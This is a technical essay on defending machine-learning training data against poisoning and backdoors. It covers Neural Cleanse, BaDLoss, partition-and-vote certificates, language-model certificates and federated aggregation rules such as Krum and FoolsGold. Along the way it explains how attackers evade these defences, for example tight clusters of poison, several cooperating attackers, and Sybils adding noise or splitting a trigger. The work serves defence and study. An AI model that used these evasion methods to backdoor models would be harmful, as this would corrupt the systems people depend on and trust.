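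With several attacks in the data, the one that the network learns fastest can fill the whole quota of flagged examples. The network does not learn every attack quickly. When Alex and colleagues combined seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the loss on the single-pixel examples stayed above that of clean pictures throughout training. The loss on examples from Narcissus, the attack with an optimised trigger, started above that of clean pictures and ended below it, so whether this method catches Narcissus depends on the epoch at which the developer measures the loss.

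### Looking for an abnormally small trigger

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, start from the classes instead of the examples. For each class, they ask how much of a picture one would have to change to make the model put almost any picture in that class. An attacked class has a shortcut, namely the attacker's trigger, so a small change is enough. For a candidate class $y_t$, a program searches for the smallest such change by minimising

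$$\sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta),\; y_t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over clean pictures $x$. The mask $m$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, $\Delta$ holds the replacement colours, and the last term penalises a large mask. The program raises or lowers $\lambda$ so that the change still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

This produces one trigger size per class. The developer then finds the median size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from that median. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its trigger size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The developer marks a class as attacked if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Wang and colleagues tested six models with one attacked class each. The index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in the clean versions.

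Invented trigger sizes, in pixels, show what happens in a model with ten classes:

| Attacked classes | Their trigger sizes | Sizes for the clean classes | Median | 1.4826 × MAD | Index of the attacked classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 | 97.5 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12, 14, 15, 16 | 90, 95, 100, 105, 115, 120 | 92.5 | 37.1 | 2.1 to 2.2 |
| 6 | 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 | 90, 100, 105, 115 | 19 | 8.9 | 0.1 to 0.8 |

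A single attacked class is easy to detect. When four classes are attacked, they barely exceed the threshold, because their small triggers have doubled the measure of spread. When six are attacked, the median is the size of an attacker's trigger, so no attacked class stands out. The four clean classes have indices of 8 or more, but the method ignores unusually large triggers.

Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that most classes are clean, because an attacker who planted many backdoors in one model would risk detection. This is reasonable for one attacker, but six independent attackers may each plant a single backdoor with the same caution, without any of them knowing the total.

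To screen training examples this way, the developer finds the neurons that respond to the reconstructed trigger and removes the examples that activate them strongly. If no class stands out, the developer removes nothing.

### What happened when the attacks were combined

Alex and colleagues tested these four methods and four others, first against one attack at a time and then against all the attacks together. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette, a ten-class set of about 9,500 larger photographs. In the combined runs, poisoned examples made up about 8% of CIFAR-10, 10% of GTSRB and 9% of Imagenette. After each screening or repair, they measured the success rate of every attack. The table gives the averages.

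| Method | CIFAR-10, single attacks | CIFAR-10, all seven | GTSRB, single attacks | GTSRB, all six | Imagenette, single attacks | Imagenette, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% | 65.9% | 50.6% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% | 46.9% | 52.1% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% | 44.0% | 30.6% |
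| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% | 71.0% | 32.8% |
| Frequency analysis | 9.9% | 75.3% | 61.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Cognitive distillation | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% | 57.9% | 24.7% |
| Poisoned sample sensitivity | 82.0% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 88.2% | 71.5% | 44.9% |
| Causal backdoor defence | 9.7% | 15.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 16.8% | 25.5% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 19.2% |

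Frequency analysis checks a picture's frequencies for patterns that suggest poisoning. Cognitive distillation finds the smallest part of each picture that produces the same output as the whole, on the theory that a trigger needs very little of the picture to work. Poisoned sample sensitivity measures how much distorting a picture changes the activations. The causal defence trains a weak model that should mostly learn backdoors, then trains a second model to avoid whatever the first one learned.

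Of the eight older methods, only the causal defence kept attack success low throughout, but it cut clean accuracy by 21 points on CIFAR-10, 25 on GTSRB and 32 on Imagenette. With each of the other seven, at least one attack on each dataset succeeded at a high rate. Frequency analysis also reduced clean accuracy sharply, to about 33%, in the single-attack runs on CIFAR-10.

Neural Cleanse shows the effect of combining attacks most clearly. On GTSRB, it cut the average success rate of single attacks to 9.7%, but against all six at once its results were identical to having no defence, which means it flagged nothing. Alex and colleagues attribute this to the shifted median. That explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven attacks can cover most of the ten classes. But GTSRB has 43 classes, so six small triggers would hardly move the median, and something else must have gone wrong. Perhaps the combined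 attacks made the network easier to push towards clean classes too. A list of the 43 trigger sizes would show whether this happened.

The explanation for activation clustering's poor performance is also uncertain, because it depends on two attacks sharing a target class, and the two versions of the paper differ on whether that could happen. The preprint that Alex and colleagues released in August 2024 gives every attack its own target, while the final version describes targets as drawn at random, so two attacks could share one. Most of the results are the same in both versions. Activation clustering was already weak against single attacks, so the extra attackers may not explain much of this weakness.

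The table broadly shows that existing defences fail against several attacks at once. The number of attacks explains the failures of Neural Cleanse and spectral signatures on the first two datasets, but it explains the other failures much less well. On Imagenette, contrary to the usual account, average attack success was lower for the combination than for single attacks with six of the eight older methods.

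### BaDLoss, step by step

A network learns the examples from some attacks too fast and those from others too slowly. Alex and colleagues' method, BaDLoss, removes both kinds by comparing each example with examples the developer knows are clean.

1. The developer puts 250 trusted clean examples into the training set.
2. The developer trains a first model for 30% of the planned epochs and records the loss on every example after each one. Example $i$ then has a loss curve $s_i$, a list of 30 numbers if the full run has 100 epochs. Combined attacks can make the average loss jump suddenly, so the program skips any epoch whose average is more than twice that of the last three epochs it kept.
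3. For each example, the program finds the 50 trusted curves closest to $s_i$ and computes the anomaly score
$$A_i = \sum_{g \in N_i} \ln\big(\lVert s_i - g \rVert_2 + 10^{-8}\big)$$
where $N_i$ is the set of those 50 curves. The tiny constant only prevents the logarithm of zero.
4. The developer discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores.
5. The developer trains a new model from scratch on the remaining 60%.

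Suppose a trusted example has losses of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 over three epochs. An ordinary example with losses of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 is at a distance of 0.17 from it. A poisoned example that the model learns quickly, with losses of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.0, is at a distance of 1.44, and one that it learns slowly, with losses of 2.5, 2.2 and 1.5, is at 1.64. Both poisoned examples therefore stand out, whereas Anti-Backdoor Learning would catch only the one learned quickly.

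The whole procedure takes about as much computation as one ordinary training run, so computing power is not the obstacle. The first run takes 30 epochs, recording the losses adds the equivalent of about ten more, and training for 100 epochs on 60% of the data is equivalent to 60 epochs on all of it. By comparison, Neural Cleanse took the equivalent of about 200 epochs to search ten classes for triggers and about 860 to search 43.

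In the final version of the paper, BaDLoss reduced average attack success to 7.98% on CIFAR-10, 10.29% on GTSRB and 19.17% on Imagenette. The averages for the eight other defences were 63.44%, 74.83% and 41.74%. (Readers may also meet 64.48% and 84.28% for the first two datasets. Those figures come from the 2024 preprint, which tested six other defences and evidently counted the undefended model as a seventh.)

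The best older method that left clean accuracy intact is a better comparison than an average over eight methods, which is easy to beat because some of them did nothing. BaDLoss was far ahead of that method on CIFAR-10 (spectral signatures, 46.4%) and GTSRB (frequency analysis, 73.9%). On Imagenette the choice is close, because cognitive distillation reached 24.7% with clean accuracy 2.5 points higher than BaDLoss.

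Some attacks worked much more often than the averages suggest. The attack using striped pictures with correct labels still succeeded 33.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 53.2% on Imagenette, where it had succeeded 56.5% of the time without a defence. The frequency attack still succeeded 49.3% of the time on GTSRB. For someone facing independent attackers, an average success rate of 19% across five backdoors could mean that three are gone and two still work, which is roughly what happened on Imagenette.

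The largest test used ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, with 0.28% of the pictures poisoned. BaDLoss reduced average attack success from 88.57% to 15.61%, and clean accuracy fell from 57.99% to 54.49%. Three of the five attacks dropped below 3%. The stripe attack, which used only about 120 poisoned pictures, still succeeded 46% of the time.

### The cost of discarding 40% of the data

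Alex and colleagues also varied the share the developer removes. The 11.35% in this table and the 7.98% above are for the same setting. Nearly all the difference comes from one attack, the faint random noise, which suggests that repeated runs can vary a good deal.

| Share removed | CIFAR-10, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | GTSRB, attack success | GTSRB, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
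| 10% | 82.24% | 91.33% | 48.16% | 96.84% |
| 20% | 60.24% | 90.95% | 35.94% | 97.59% |
| 30% | 33.25% | 89.88% | 24.47% | 96.06% |
| 40% | 11.35% | 88.43% | 10.53% | 94.75% |
| 50% | 6.39% | 85.75% | 4.96% | 91.45% |

On CIFAR-10, BaDLoss left most of the attacks working when it removed 20% of the data, even though that was well over twice the amount of poison. Spectral signatures did better while removing only 15%. Some of BaDLoss's lead on this dataset may therefore come from removing 40% of the data, and nobody has reported how the older methods perform with a cut that large. On GTSRB, loss curves seem to be the better signal, since BaDLoss with a 10% cut beat every older method except the causal defence.

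The 40% cut raised the error rate on clean data from 8.2% to 11.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9% to 5.3% on GTSRB. These increases are small in percentage points, but the screened model misread nearly twice as many traffic signs.

BaDLoss rejected 95.1% of the poisoned examples in the combined GTSRB test. Out of every 1,000 pictures, it discarded about 95 poisoned ones and 305 clean ones, leaving five poisoned pictures among the remaining 600. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet-1k, where a 40% cut removes 480,000 pictures to catch about 3,400 poisoned ones.

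BaDLoss rejected a larger share of clean examples from rare classes than from common ones. It rejected 25.5% of the clean examples in the largest GTSRB classes, which have about 1,300 pictures each, and 52.5% in the smallest, which have about 140 each. That leaves fewer than 70 clean pictures for training in each of the smallest classes. A model trains on a rare class less often, so the loss curves for that class are more erratic and end up far from those of the trusted examples. In a text dataset, clean examples in uncommon languages or on specialist subjects could well be rejected more often for the same reason. The developer could choose trusted examples from every class, a remedy that Alex and colleagues suggest but did not test.

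### Trusted examples, and attackers who know the filter

The developer can't get 250 clean examples by drawing them at random from the dataset. If 8% of the dataset is poisoned, about 20 of the 250 would be poisoned pictures. Checking labels by hand isn't enough to find them, because the striped pictures have correct labels. The examples have to come from a source that the developer controls, and they have to resemble the rest of the data, or ordinary examples will look anomalous beside them. A set of 250 examples also can't represent more than a quarter of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

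Attackers may also adapt. BaDLoss depends on poison having an unusual loss curve, so an attacker who made a model learn the poison at an ordinary pace would evade it. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this but did not test it. They argue that designing such an attack would take too many training runs to be practical. That is not very reassuring, since an attacker could experiment on a small model and hope the result carries over.

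Other attackers make this kind of tuning harder. How fast a model learns a trigger depends partly on how many examples carry it. Models learned the random-noise attack more slowly than clean data when its share was small, but faster when its share was larger. A lone attacker can plan around the number of examples he poisons, but aligned attackers with the same trigger would change the pace without his knowing. Cooperating attackers could avoid this by agreeing on a total number of poisoned examples. This is also untested.

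### Poison that looks normal in company

There is direct evidence of what happens when an attacker plans around a filter, although it comes from simpler models. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied nontargeted attacks on linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The attacker added at most 3% poison. The developer then removed the most anomalous 5% of each class, using one of five detectors:

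- distance from the average example of the class
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- loss under a model trained on all the data
- distance from the few directions that describe most of the data
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour

The last detector removes a lone poisoned point because its nearest neighbours are far away. If six poisoned points sit close together, each has five near neighbours, so all six look normal even though the group is far from the clean data. Grouping also works against two of the other detectors. A tight group can pull the main directions of the data towards itself, and it makes the model more likely to fit the whole group, which lowers the loss on every member.

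The two detectors based on class averages are more robust, because 3% of the data can't move an average very far. Against those, Koh and colleagues treated the detector's limits as constraints and searched for the most damaging points that satisfied them. They also proved that, for common linear classifiers and under fairly mild conditions, an attacker who can achieve an effect with scattered points can also achieve it with one tight group of points per class.

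Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%, despite the detectors. For the Enron data, 3% is about 124 emails. The earlier attacks tested against the same detectors all failed, so a detector that stops standard attacks in a test may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

These experiments favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues also ran each detector separately and did not plant backdoors. Still, the experiments show that adding more poison of the same kind can make each piece look less suspicious. Cooperating attackers give one another's poisoned examples close neighbours, but independent attackers mostly don't unless they use the same tool.

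A developer who knows which account supplied each example could try the neighbour test twice, once on the pooled data and once within each account. Suppose 50 accounts each submit 500 examples, including five poisoned ones, and all the poisoned examples are similar. In the pooled data, each poisoned example has 249 near neighbours and passes the test. Within its own account it has only four, so its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away and the example stands out. This suggestion is untested, and it fails once an account submits six poisoned examples.

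### Language-model data

Text data needs such screening as much as image data does. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that several triggers can coexist in a language model without weakening one another, which agrees with the image experiments. It does not test whether a filter could have found the triggers in the training data.

No published method for screening language-model data appears to have been tested against several attacks at once. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, still cites work from 2018, including spectral signatures, for removing suspicious examples before training. Recent tools such as *ToxScreen* instead check the finished model, for auditors who never see the data. Wu and colleagues tried two text filters on poisoned benchmarks, and the filters caught almost nothing,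 even when the data contained only one attack at a time.

Most of the methods above don't transfer directly to a set of prompts and answers. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse all work class by class, and such a set has no classes. A developer could group the examples by task or subject, but an attacker's examples might then be spread over many groups. BaDLoss needs only a loss for each example, so it is the easiest to adapt to fine-tuning. In pretraining, a model usually goes through most of the text only about once, so the developer would have to run saved copies of the model over the data repeatedly to get loss curves.

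Suppose nonetheless that a BaDLoss-style filter caught 95.1% of the poison in the invented fine-tuning set, as BaDLoss did on GTSRB. If ten of the 200 accounts fill their allowance of 500 with poison, 5,000 of the 100,000 examples are poisoned. Removing 40,000 examples would leave about 245 poisoned ones and discard more than 35,000 clean ones. If the ten attackers were independent, each would have about 25 examples left, too few for any of the backdoors in the language-model experiments described so far. If they cooperated, all 245 examples would share one trigger, which is enough for some of those backdoors.

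## Training so that a few hostile contributors cannot decide the outcome

Screening lets some poison through, and what remains may be enough for attackers who share a trigger to plant a backdoor. The developer can also train in a way that stops a few hostile contributors from changing the result, without identifying them. One approach is to train many models on separate parts of the data and have them vote. Another limits how far any one contributor can move a shared model, and comes from systems in which contributors keep their data to themselves.

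### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the standard version of the voting method:

1. A fixed rule, based on a hash of each example, assigns every example to one of $k$ parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. Each model votes on a new input, and the label with the most votes wins. A fixed order of the labels settles ties.

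A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning label $A$ to the runner-up $B$. $A$ then loses a vote and $B$ gains one, so the lead shrinks by two. If attackers corrupt $h$ parts, $A$ still wins as long as

$$n_A - h > n_B + h, \quad\text{that is,}\quad h < \frac{n_A - n_B}{2}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the original vote counts. With the rule for ties included, the certificate is

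$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - \max_{c \neq A}(n_c + t_c)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_c$ is 1 if label $c$ would win a tie against $A$, and 0 otherwise. The prediction can't change if attackers add or remove at most $\rho$ examples in total. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part.

The proof assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned example gives an attacker complete control of a model. The bound doesn't depend on who supplied the poison, so it is the same for one attacker with ten poisoned examples as for ten unconnected attackers with one each.

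A developer usually has only the dataset that may be poisoned, but the certificate still applies. If the vote on that data has a certificate of 11, removing any 11 examples would leave the prediction unchanged, so no 11 poisoned examples can be responsible for it. This also works for an input that carries a trigger, though *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

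### Splitting by contributor

Suppose the 200 accounts in the invented inventory each label 500 requests to an assistant as "refuse", "allow" or "ask a person". The developer trains 50 classifiers on the 100,000 examples. For one request, 35 classifiers vote "refuse", 12 vote "allow" and 3 vote "ask a person".

If the developer split the data by example, the certificate covers up to 11 added examples or five altered ones. One hostile account with 500 poisoned examples far exceeds that limit, because its examples can end up in all 50 parts.

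The developer could instead assign whole accounts to parts, four accounts to each. Each contributor's data then goes into a single part and can change only one vote. With 11 hostile contributors in 11 different parts, "refuse" still wins by at least 24 votes to 23, but with 12 it could lose 24 to 23.

Levine and Feizi did not publish this contributor-level certificate, but it follows from their proof if "contributor" replaces "example" throughout. It doesn't depend on how many examples each contributor supplies. A contributor with 5,000 examples would still control only one vote, though keeping that many together would make the models' training sets very uneven in size.

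The certificate holds only if one person can't easily create many identities. One person with 12 Sybil accounts in different parts could overturn this vote, and with 26 could control most of the models. The identity checks described earlier therefore determine whether a certificate that covers 11 accounts also covers 11 people. The certificate also requires that attackers can't reach the data through honest contributors. If a dozen freelancers copied their answers from the same poisoned web page, its author could corrupt a dozen parts without opening an account.

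Changing the result would take at least 12 hostile accounts, but 12 won't necessarily be enough. If an attacker's 12 accounts were drawn at random from the 200, they would all be in different parts only about a third of the time. They would also all have to push for "allow". If all 12 pushed for "ask a person" instead, "refuse" would still win by 23 votes to 15.

In practice, the choice between the two kinds of split is less one-sided than it looks from the certificates. The table covers the case where all hostile accounts share a trigger and each fills its allowance with poison.

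| Hostile accounts | Split by example: poisoned examples in each part | Split by contributor: parts with any poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 | 1 |
| 5 | About 50 | Up to 5 |
| 10 | About 100 | Up to 10 |
| 12 | About 120 | Up to 12 |

If one attacker's 500 examples are scattered over 50 parts, each part gets about ten, probably too few to plant a backdoor. Splitting by contributor puts all 500 in one part, where they make up a quarter of the data and would almost certainly plant a backdoor, but only in one model. Splitting by example looks much worse against ten cooperating attackers, because every part gets about 100 poisoned examples and all 50 models might learn the trigger. Splitting by contributor confines the ten accounts to ten parts, which is too few to overturn a vote of 35 to 12.

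### Steps that let one contributor reach every part

The models must not influence one another during training. Levine and Feizi found that a training recipe they had borrowed adjusted the pictures with averages from the whole dataset, even when training on only a small part, so they computed the averages separately for each part. They also sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed used to train on it, since otherwise the same data could produce a different model.

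A screening filter that trains on the pooled data, as BaDLoss does, would break the certificate in the same way, because one account's examples could affect which examples from other accounts survive the filter. The developer could run the filter separately inside each part, though a part of 2,000 examples may be too small for it to work well. Choosing training settings using the pooled data also breaks the certificate.

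A shared starting model is harder to avoid. If all 50 classifiers start from the same pretrained language model, poison in its pretraining text affects all 50 votes, and the certificate covers only the labelled requests, not the pretraining text.

The method can't protect the preference data in the inventory, because two vendors each supply half of the pairs. Splitting by vendor gives only two votes, so one hostile vendor can produce a tie. Splitting by labeller would give many more votes, but staff at one vendor who can edit all of its files could corrupt half of those votes.

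### Published certificates and what they cost

The certificate can never exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate requires many parts, which leaves each model with less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets. The fourth column gives the largest attack under which at least half of the test images provably keep their correct label.

| Dataset | Parts | What attackers can change | Changes withstood | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
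|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | Anything | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | Anything | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | Anything | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | Anything | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Anything | None | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| GTSRB | 50 | Anything | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| GTSRB | 100 | Anything | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | Labels only | 392 | 89.02% | 75.83% |
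| GTSRB | 400 | Labels only | 176 | 95.80% | 83.60% |

Handwritten digits are easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 examples, and the vote then averages out the mistakes. On CIFAR-10, however, the vote was right only about 70% of the time, compared with more than 90% for ordinary training in the experiments described earlier, and the guarantee covered only nine examples out of 50,000. Going from 50 parts to 250 lowered both figures because the weaker models agreed less often.

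The last two rows come from a variant for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn from all the unlabelled pictures, and only the labels are divided into parts. This suits a developer who supplies the pictures and hires workers to label them. If the labels were divided by worker, the certificate would count hostile workers instead of wrong labels, but the developer would need hundreds of workers to get a certificate as large as 392.

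All of these figures come from splitting the data by example. If each part instead held all the data from a few contributors, it would reflect those people's habits and favourite subjects. Models trained on different parts would then probably disagree more, which would narrow the leads and shrink the certificates.

Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, following a fixed pattern, so that each model has more training data. Bagging, an older technique, gives each model a random sample of the data, and its guarantee holds only with a certain probability. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition and vote comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any method could achieve, if its unproven conjecture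 is true and the models use data as efficiently as possible. If so, there may be little room to improve the method itself, and the most promising way to get larger certificates is to use models that learn from fewer examples, which pretrained language models do well.

### Certificates for language models

Text is harder to certify than a label because a language model generates each token from the ones before it, so poison that changes the third token can also change the rest of the answer. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on each token and continue from the winning one. The certificate for a whole passage is the smallest certificate of any of its tokens.

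A stability guarantee means that the poison can't change any token, while a validity guarantee means only that it can't produce one particular harmful output. Validity is often what matters, since some changes, such as beginning an answer with "Certainly" instead of "Sure", are harmless. It also usually holds against more poison. In the invented vote, "refuse" could lose to something else after 12 corrupted votes, but "ask a person" started with only three votes and would still trail "refuse" by 20 to 18 after 15 corrupted votes.

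Their largest experiment tested agents that choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent choose a different valid tool. The maximum possible was 250, so the copies were almost unanimous on at least half of the requests.

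The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. All the copies can still agree on a wrong answer, and the certificate guarantees only that a small amount of poison didn't cause it. The certificate also doesn't cover poison in OLMo's pretraining text, which all 500 copies share.

Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel would bring the time back down but would require much more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker retrained only the last three layers of each copy, answers came about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

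Certificates for preference training were much smaller. The next table shows the results for OLMo-1B with 20 parts and DPO. In the run-off version, the models vote again between the leading tokens.

| Preference pairs an attacker can change | First token can't change, plain vote | First token can't change, with run-off | Average length that can't change, with run-off | Average length before a chosen unsafe answer could appear |
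|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 100% | 8.1 tokens | 20.8 tokens |
| 5 | 70.2% | 96.3% | 3.7 tokens | 19.3 tokens |
| 9 | 45.5% | 62.0% | 0.8 tokens | 9.2 tokens |

A guarantee that covers less than one token has little practical use, and an attack using nine pairs is tiny. Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. However, the fine-tuning experiment used 25 times as many parts as the DPO experiment, and choosing a tool leaves less room for disagreement than writing an open-ended answer.

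The vote did much better against an actual attack than its certificate guaranteed. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than a certificate based on 20 parts can cover, to make the models mention a chosen person, company or subject. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time in the worst case for a single OLMo model, but only 5.7% of the time with 20 models voting. One likely reason is that each model trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned pairs, so some models may never have learned the behaviour. In the invented inventory, the same division leaves a lone attacker with about ten examples per part.

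### Why it matters who supplied the data

Learning theory gives another reason to keep contributors' data separate. A class of models is learnable if, for any margin $\varepsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, a finite number of examples is enough to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a model whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. A 1993 result shows that this guarantee becomes impossible once an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the dataset. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of corrupted examples grows in proportion.

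*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (2020) proves that when data comes from several sources and the developer knows which source supplied each example, a hypothesis class that is learnable from clean data is still learnable if an attacker manipulates fewer than half of the sources. The guarantee is lost if the developer merges the sources before training, even with a robust training method, because merging removes the information about who supplied each example. The result is a single dataset with a fixed fraction of poison, for which no such guarantee is possible.

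This is consistent with the theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, in which an attacker who controls some of the parties can always make a bad outcome more likely. Their attack multiplies a risk already present in honest training. That initial risk can shrink towards zero as each source supplies more data, and the increased risk shrinks with it.

The 2020 paper also proves that the number of examples per source has to grow for a model to approach the best possible performance, and that adding more sources may not help. This is a reason to avoid very low caps on how many examples each contributor can supply. With 50 examples from each of 2,000 accounts, the developer has little evidence about whether any one account is unusual.

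The guarantee applies to a model's error on ordinary inputs. A backdoor with a trigger that never occurs naturally has no effect on that error, so a model can satisfy the theorem and still contain a backdoor. To defend against backdoors, the developer needs something like the vote, which certifies the answer to a specific input.

### When contributors keep their data

In federated learning, contributors never hand over their data at all. The server sends the current model to a group of contributors, called clients, and each one trains it on their own phone or computer. They send back only an update $\Delta_k$, the change in the model's parameters, and the server adds the average to the model:

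$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_{k,t}$$

Here $w_t$ is the model in round $t$, and $n_k/n$ is client $k$'s share of the examples. The examples stay with the clients, which protects private data such as photographs and messages but prevents the server from screening the examples. Clients report the size of their own datasets, so an attacker can claim more weight by making up data.

Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed that one or two hostile clients can corrupt a model trained with ten honest ones. Each honest client held the pictures of one handwritten digit, while the hostile clients held pictures of 1 labelled as 7. The final model misclassified 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one hostile client, and 96.2% with two. This arrangement favours the attacker, because only one honest client had any pictures of 1, and two hostile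 clients were enough to outweigh it.

A single extreme update can also distort an average. If four clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter and a fifth sends 100, the average is about 20.8. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no fixed weighted sum of the updates can tolerate even one Byzantine client, meaning a client who may send anything.

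The median of those five numbers is 1.1. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) describes two rules based on this idea for cases in which fewer than half of the clients are hostile. One takes the median of each parameter separately. The other, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, so the server has to know how many attackers to expect.

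Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. For $N$ clients of whom at most $A$ are hostile, the server adds up each update's distances to its $N-A-2$ closest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) gives the condition as $N > 2A + 2$, so 20 clients can include at most eight attackers. Discarding all but one update wastes a lot of the honest clients' work, so many systems use Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the smallest totals. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Their bounds for Multi-Krum are never worse than those for Krum.

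These rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. Fung and colleagues found that Multi-Krum did especially badly when honest clients held very different data. The honest updates were far apart while the Sybils' were close together, so the server discarded the honest ones. Poisoned examples in Koh's work similarly passed the neighbour test because they were tightly grouped.

### FoolsGold and the limits of similarity

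FoolsGold, the defence that Fung and colleagues designed, treats closeness as the warning sign. Sybils with a common goal keep pushing the model in the same direction, while honest clients with different data don't. The server adds up each client's updates over time and measures the angle between every pair of totals by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Each client's weight then depends on their closest match. With the paper's default setting, a client whose highest similarity is above about 0.62 has no influence, and one below about 0.38 keeps full influence, provided that at least one client resembles nobody. (A further correction protects honest clients who happen to resemble a Sybil.)

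Unlike Krum, FoolsGold can be used without knowing the number of attackers, and it becomes more reliable as the number of Sybils grows. In the most extreme test, it stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on a system with ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, because it looks for attackers that resemble one another. When a lone attacker and five Sybils attacked at the same time, neither FoolsGold nor Multi-Krum stopped both attacks, but the two defences combined did.

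Similarity exposes copies more easily than a division of labour. Suppose each attacker's update consists of a part that they all share and a private part of equal length at a right angle to it. If the private parts are also at right angles to one another, the similarity between any two attackers is

$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

where $s$ is the shared part and $u$ a private part. FoolsGold then gives each attacker half weight, so four of them have as much influence as two honest clients. If the private parts are twice as long as the shared one, the similarity drops to 0.2 and all the attackers keep full weight.

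Fung and colleagues tested Sybils that try to create such differences on purpose by adding noise that cancels out across accounts. The attack worked when the server compared all of the model's parameters, but failed when the server compared only the most influential tenth or fewer, because noise in those parameters would have weakened the attack. Sybils can also defeat FoolsGold by sending poison only in rounds when their updates look different enough, but at the strictest setting this took at least ten Sybils for every honest client with opposing data.

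Either approach can harm honest contributors. Krum tends to discard unusual updates, and FoolsGold discards similar ones. Five people who write in the same rare language might send updates that are unlike everyone else's but similar to one another, so a server that combined the two methods could penalise them twice.

Scale and privacy also limit these defenses. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold has to store clients' updates and compare every pair of clients, which means about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 clients. All of these rules need individual updates, which many federated systems encrypt so that the server learns only their sum. *ByzSecAgg* is one attempt to keep updates private while still defending against hostile clients.

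### Splitting one trigger among several attackers

In 2020, Xie and colleagues introduced the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which attackers split the trigger among themselves. Four clients might each train on a different quarter of a patch, and the whole patch later sets off the backdoor. The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* repeats the usual conclusion that this works better and is harder to detect than an attack with a single trigger.

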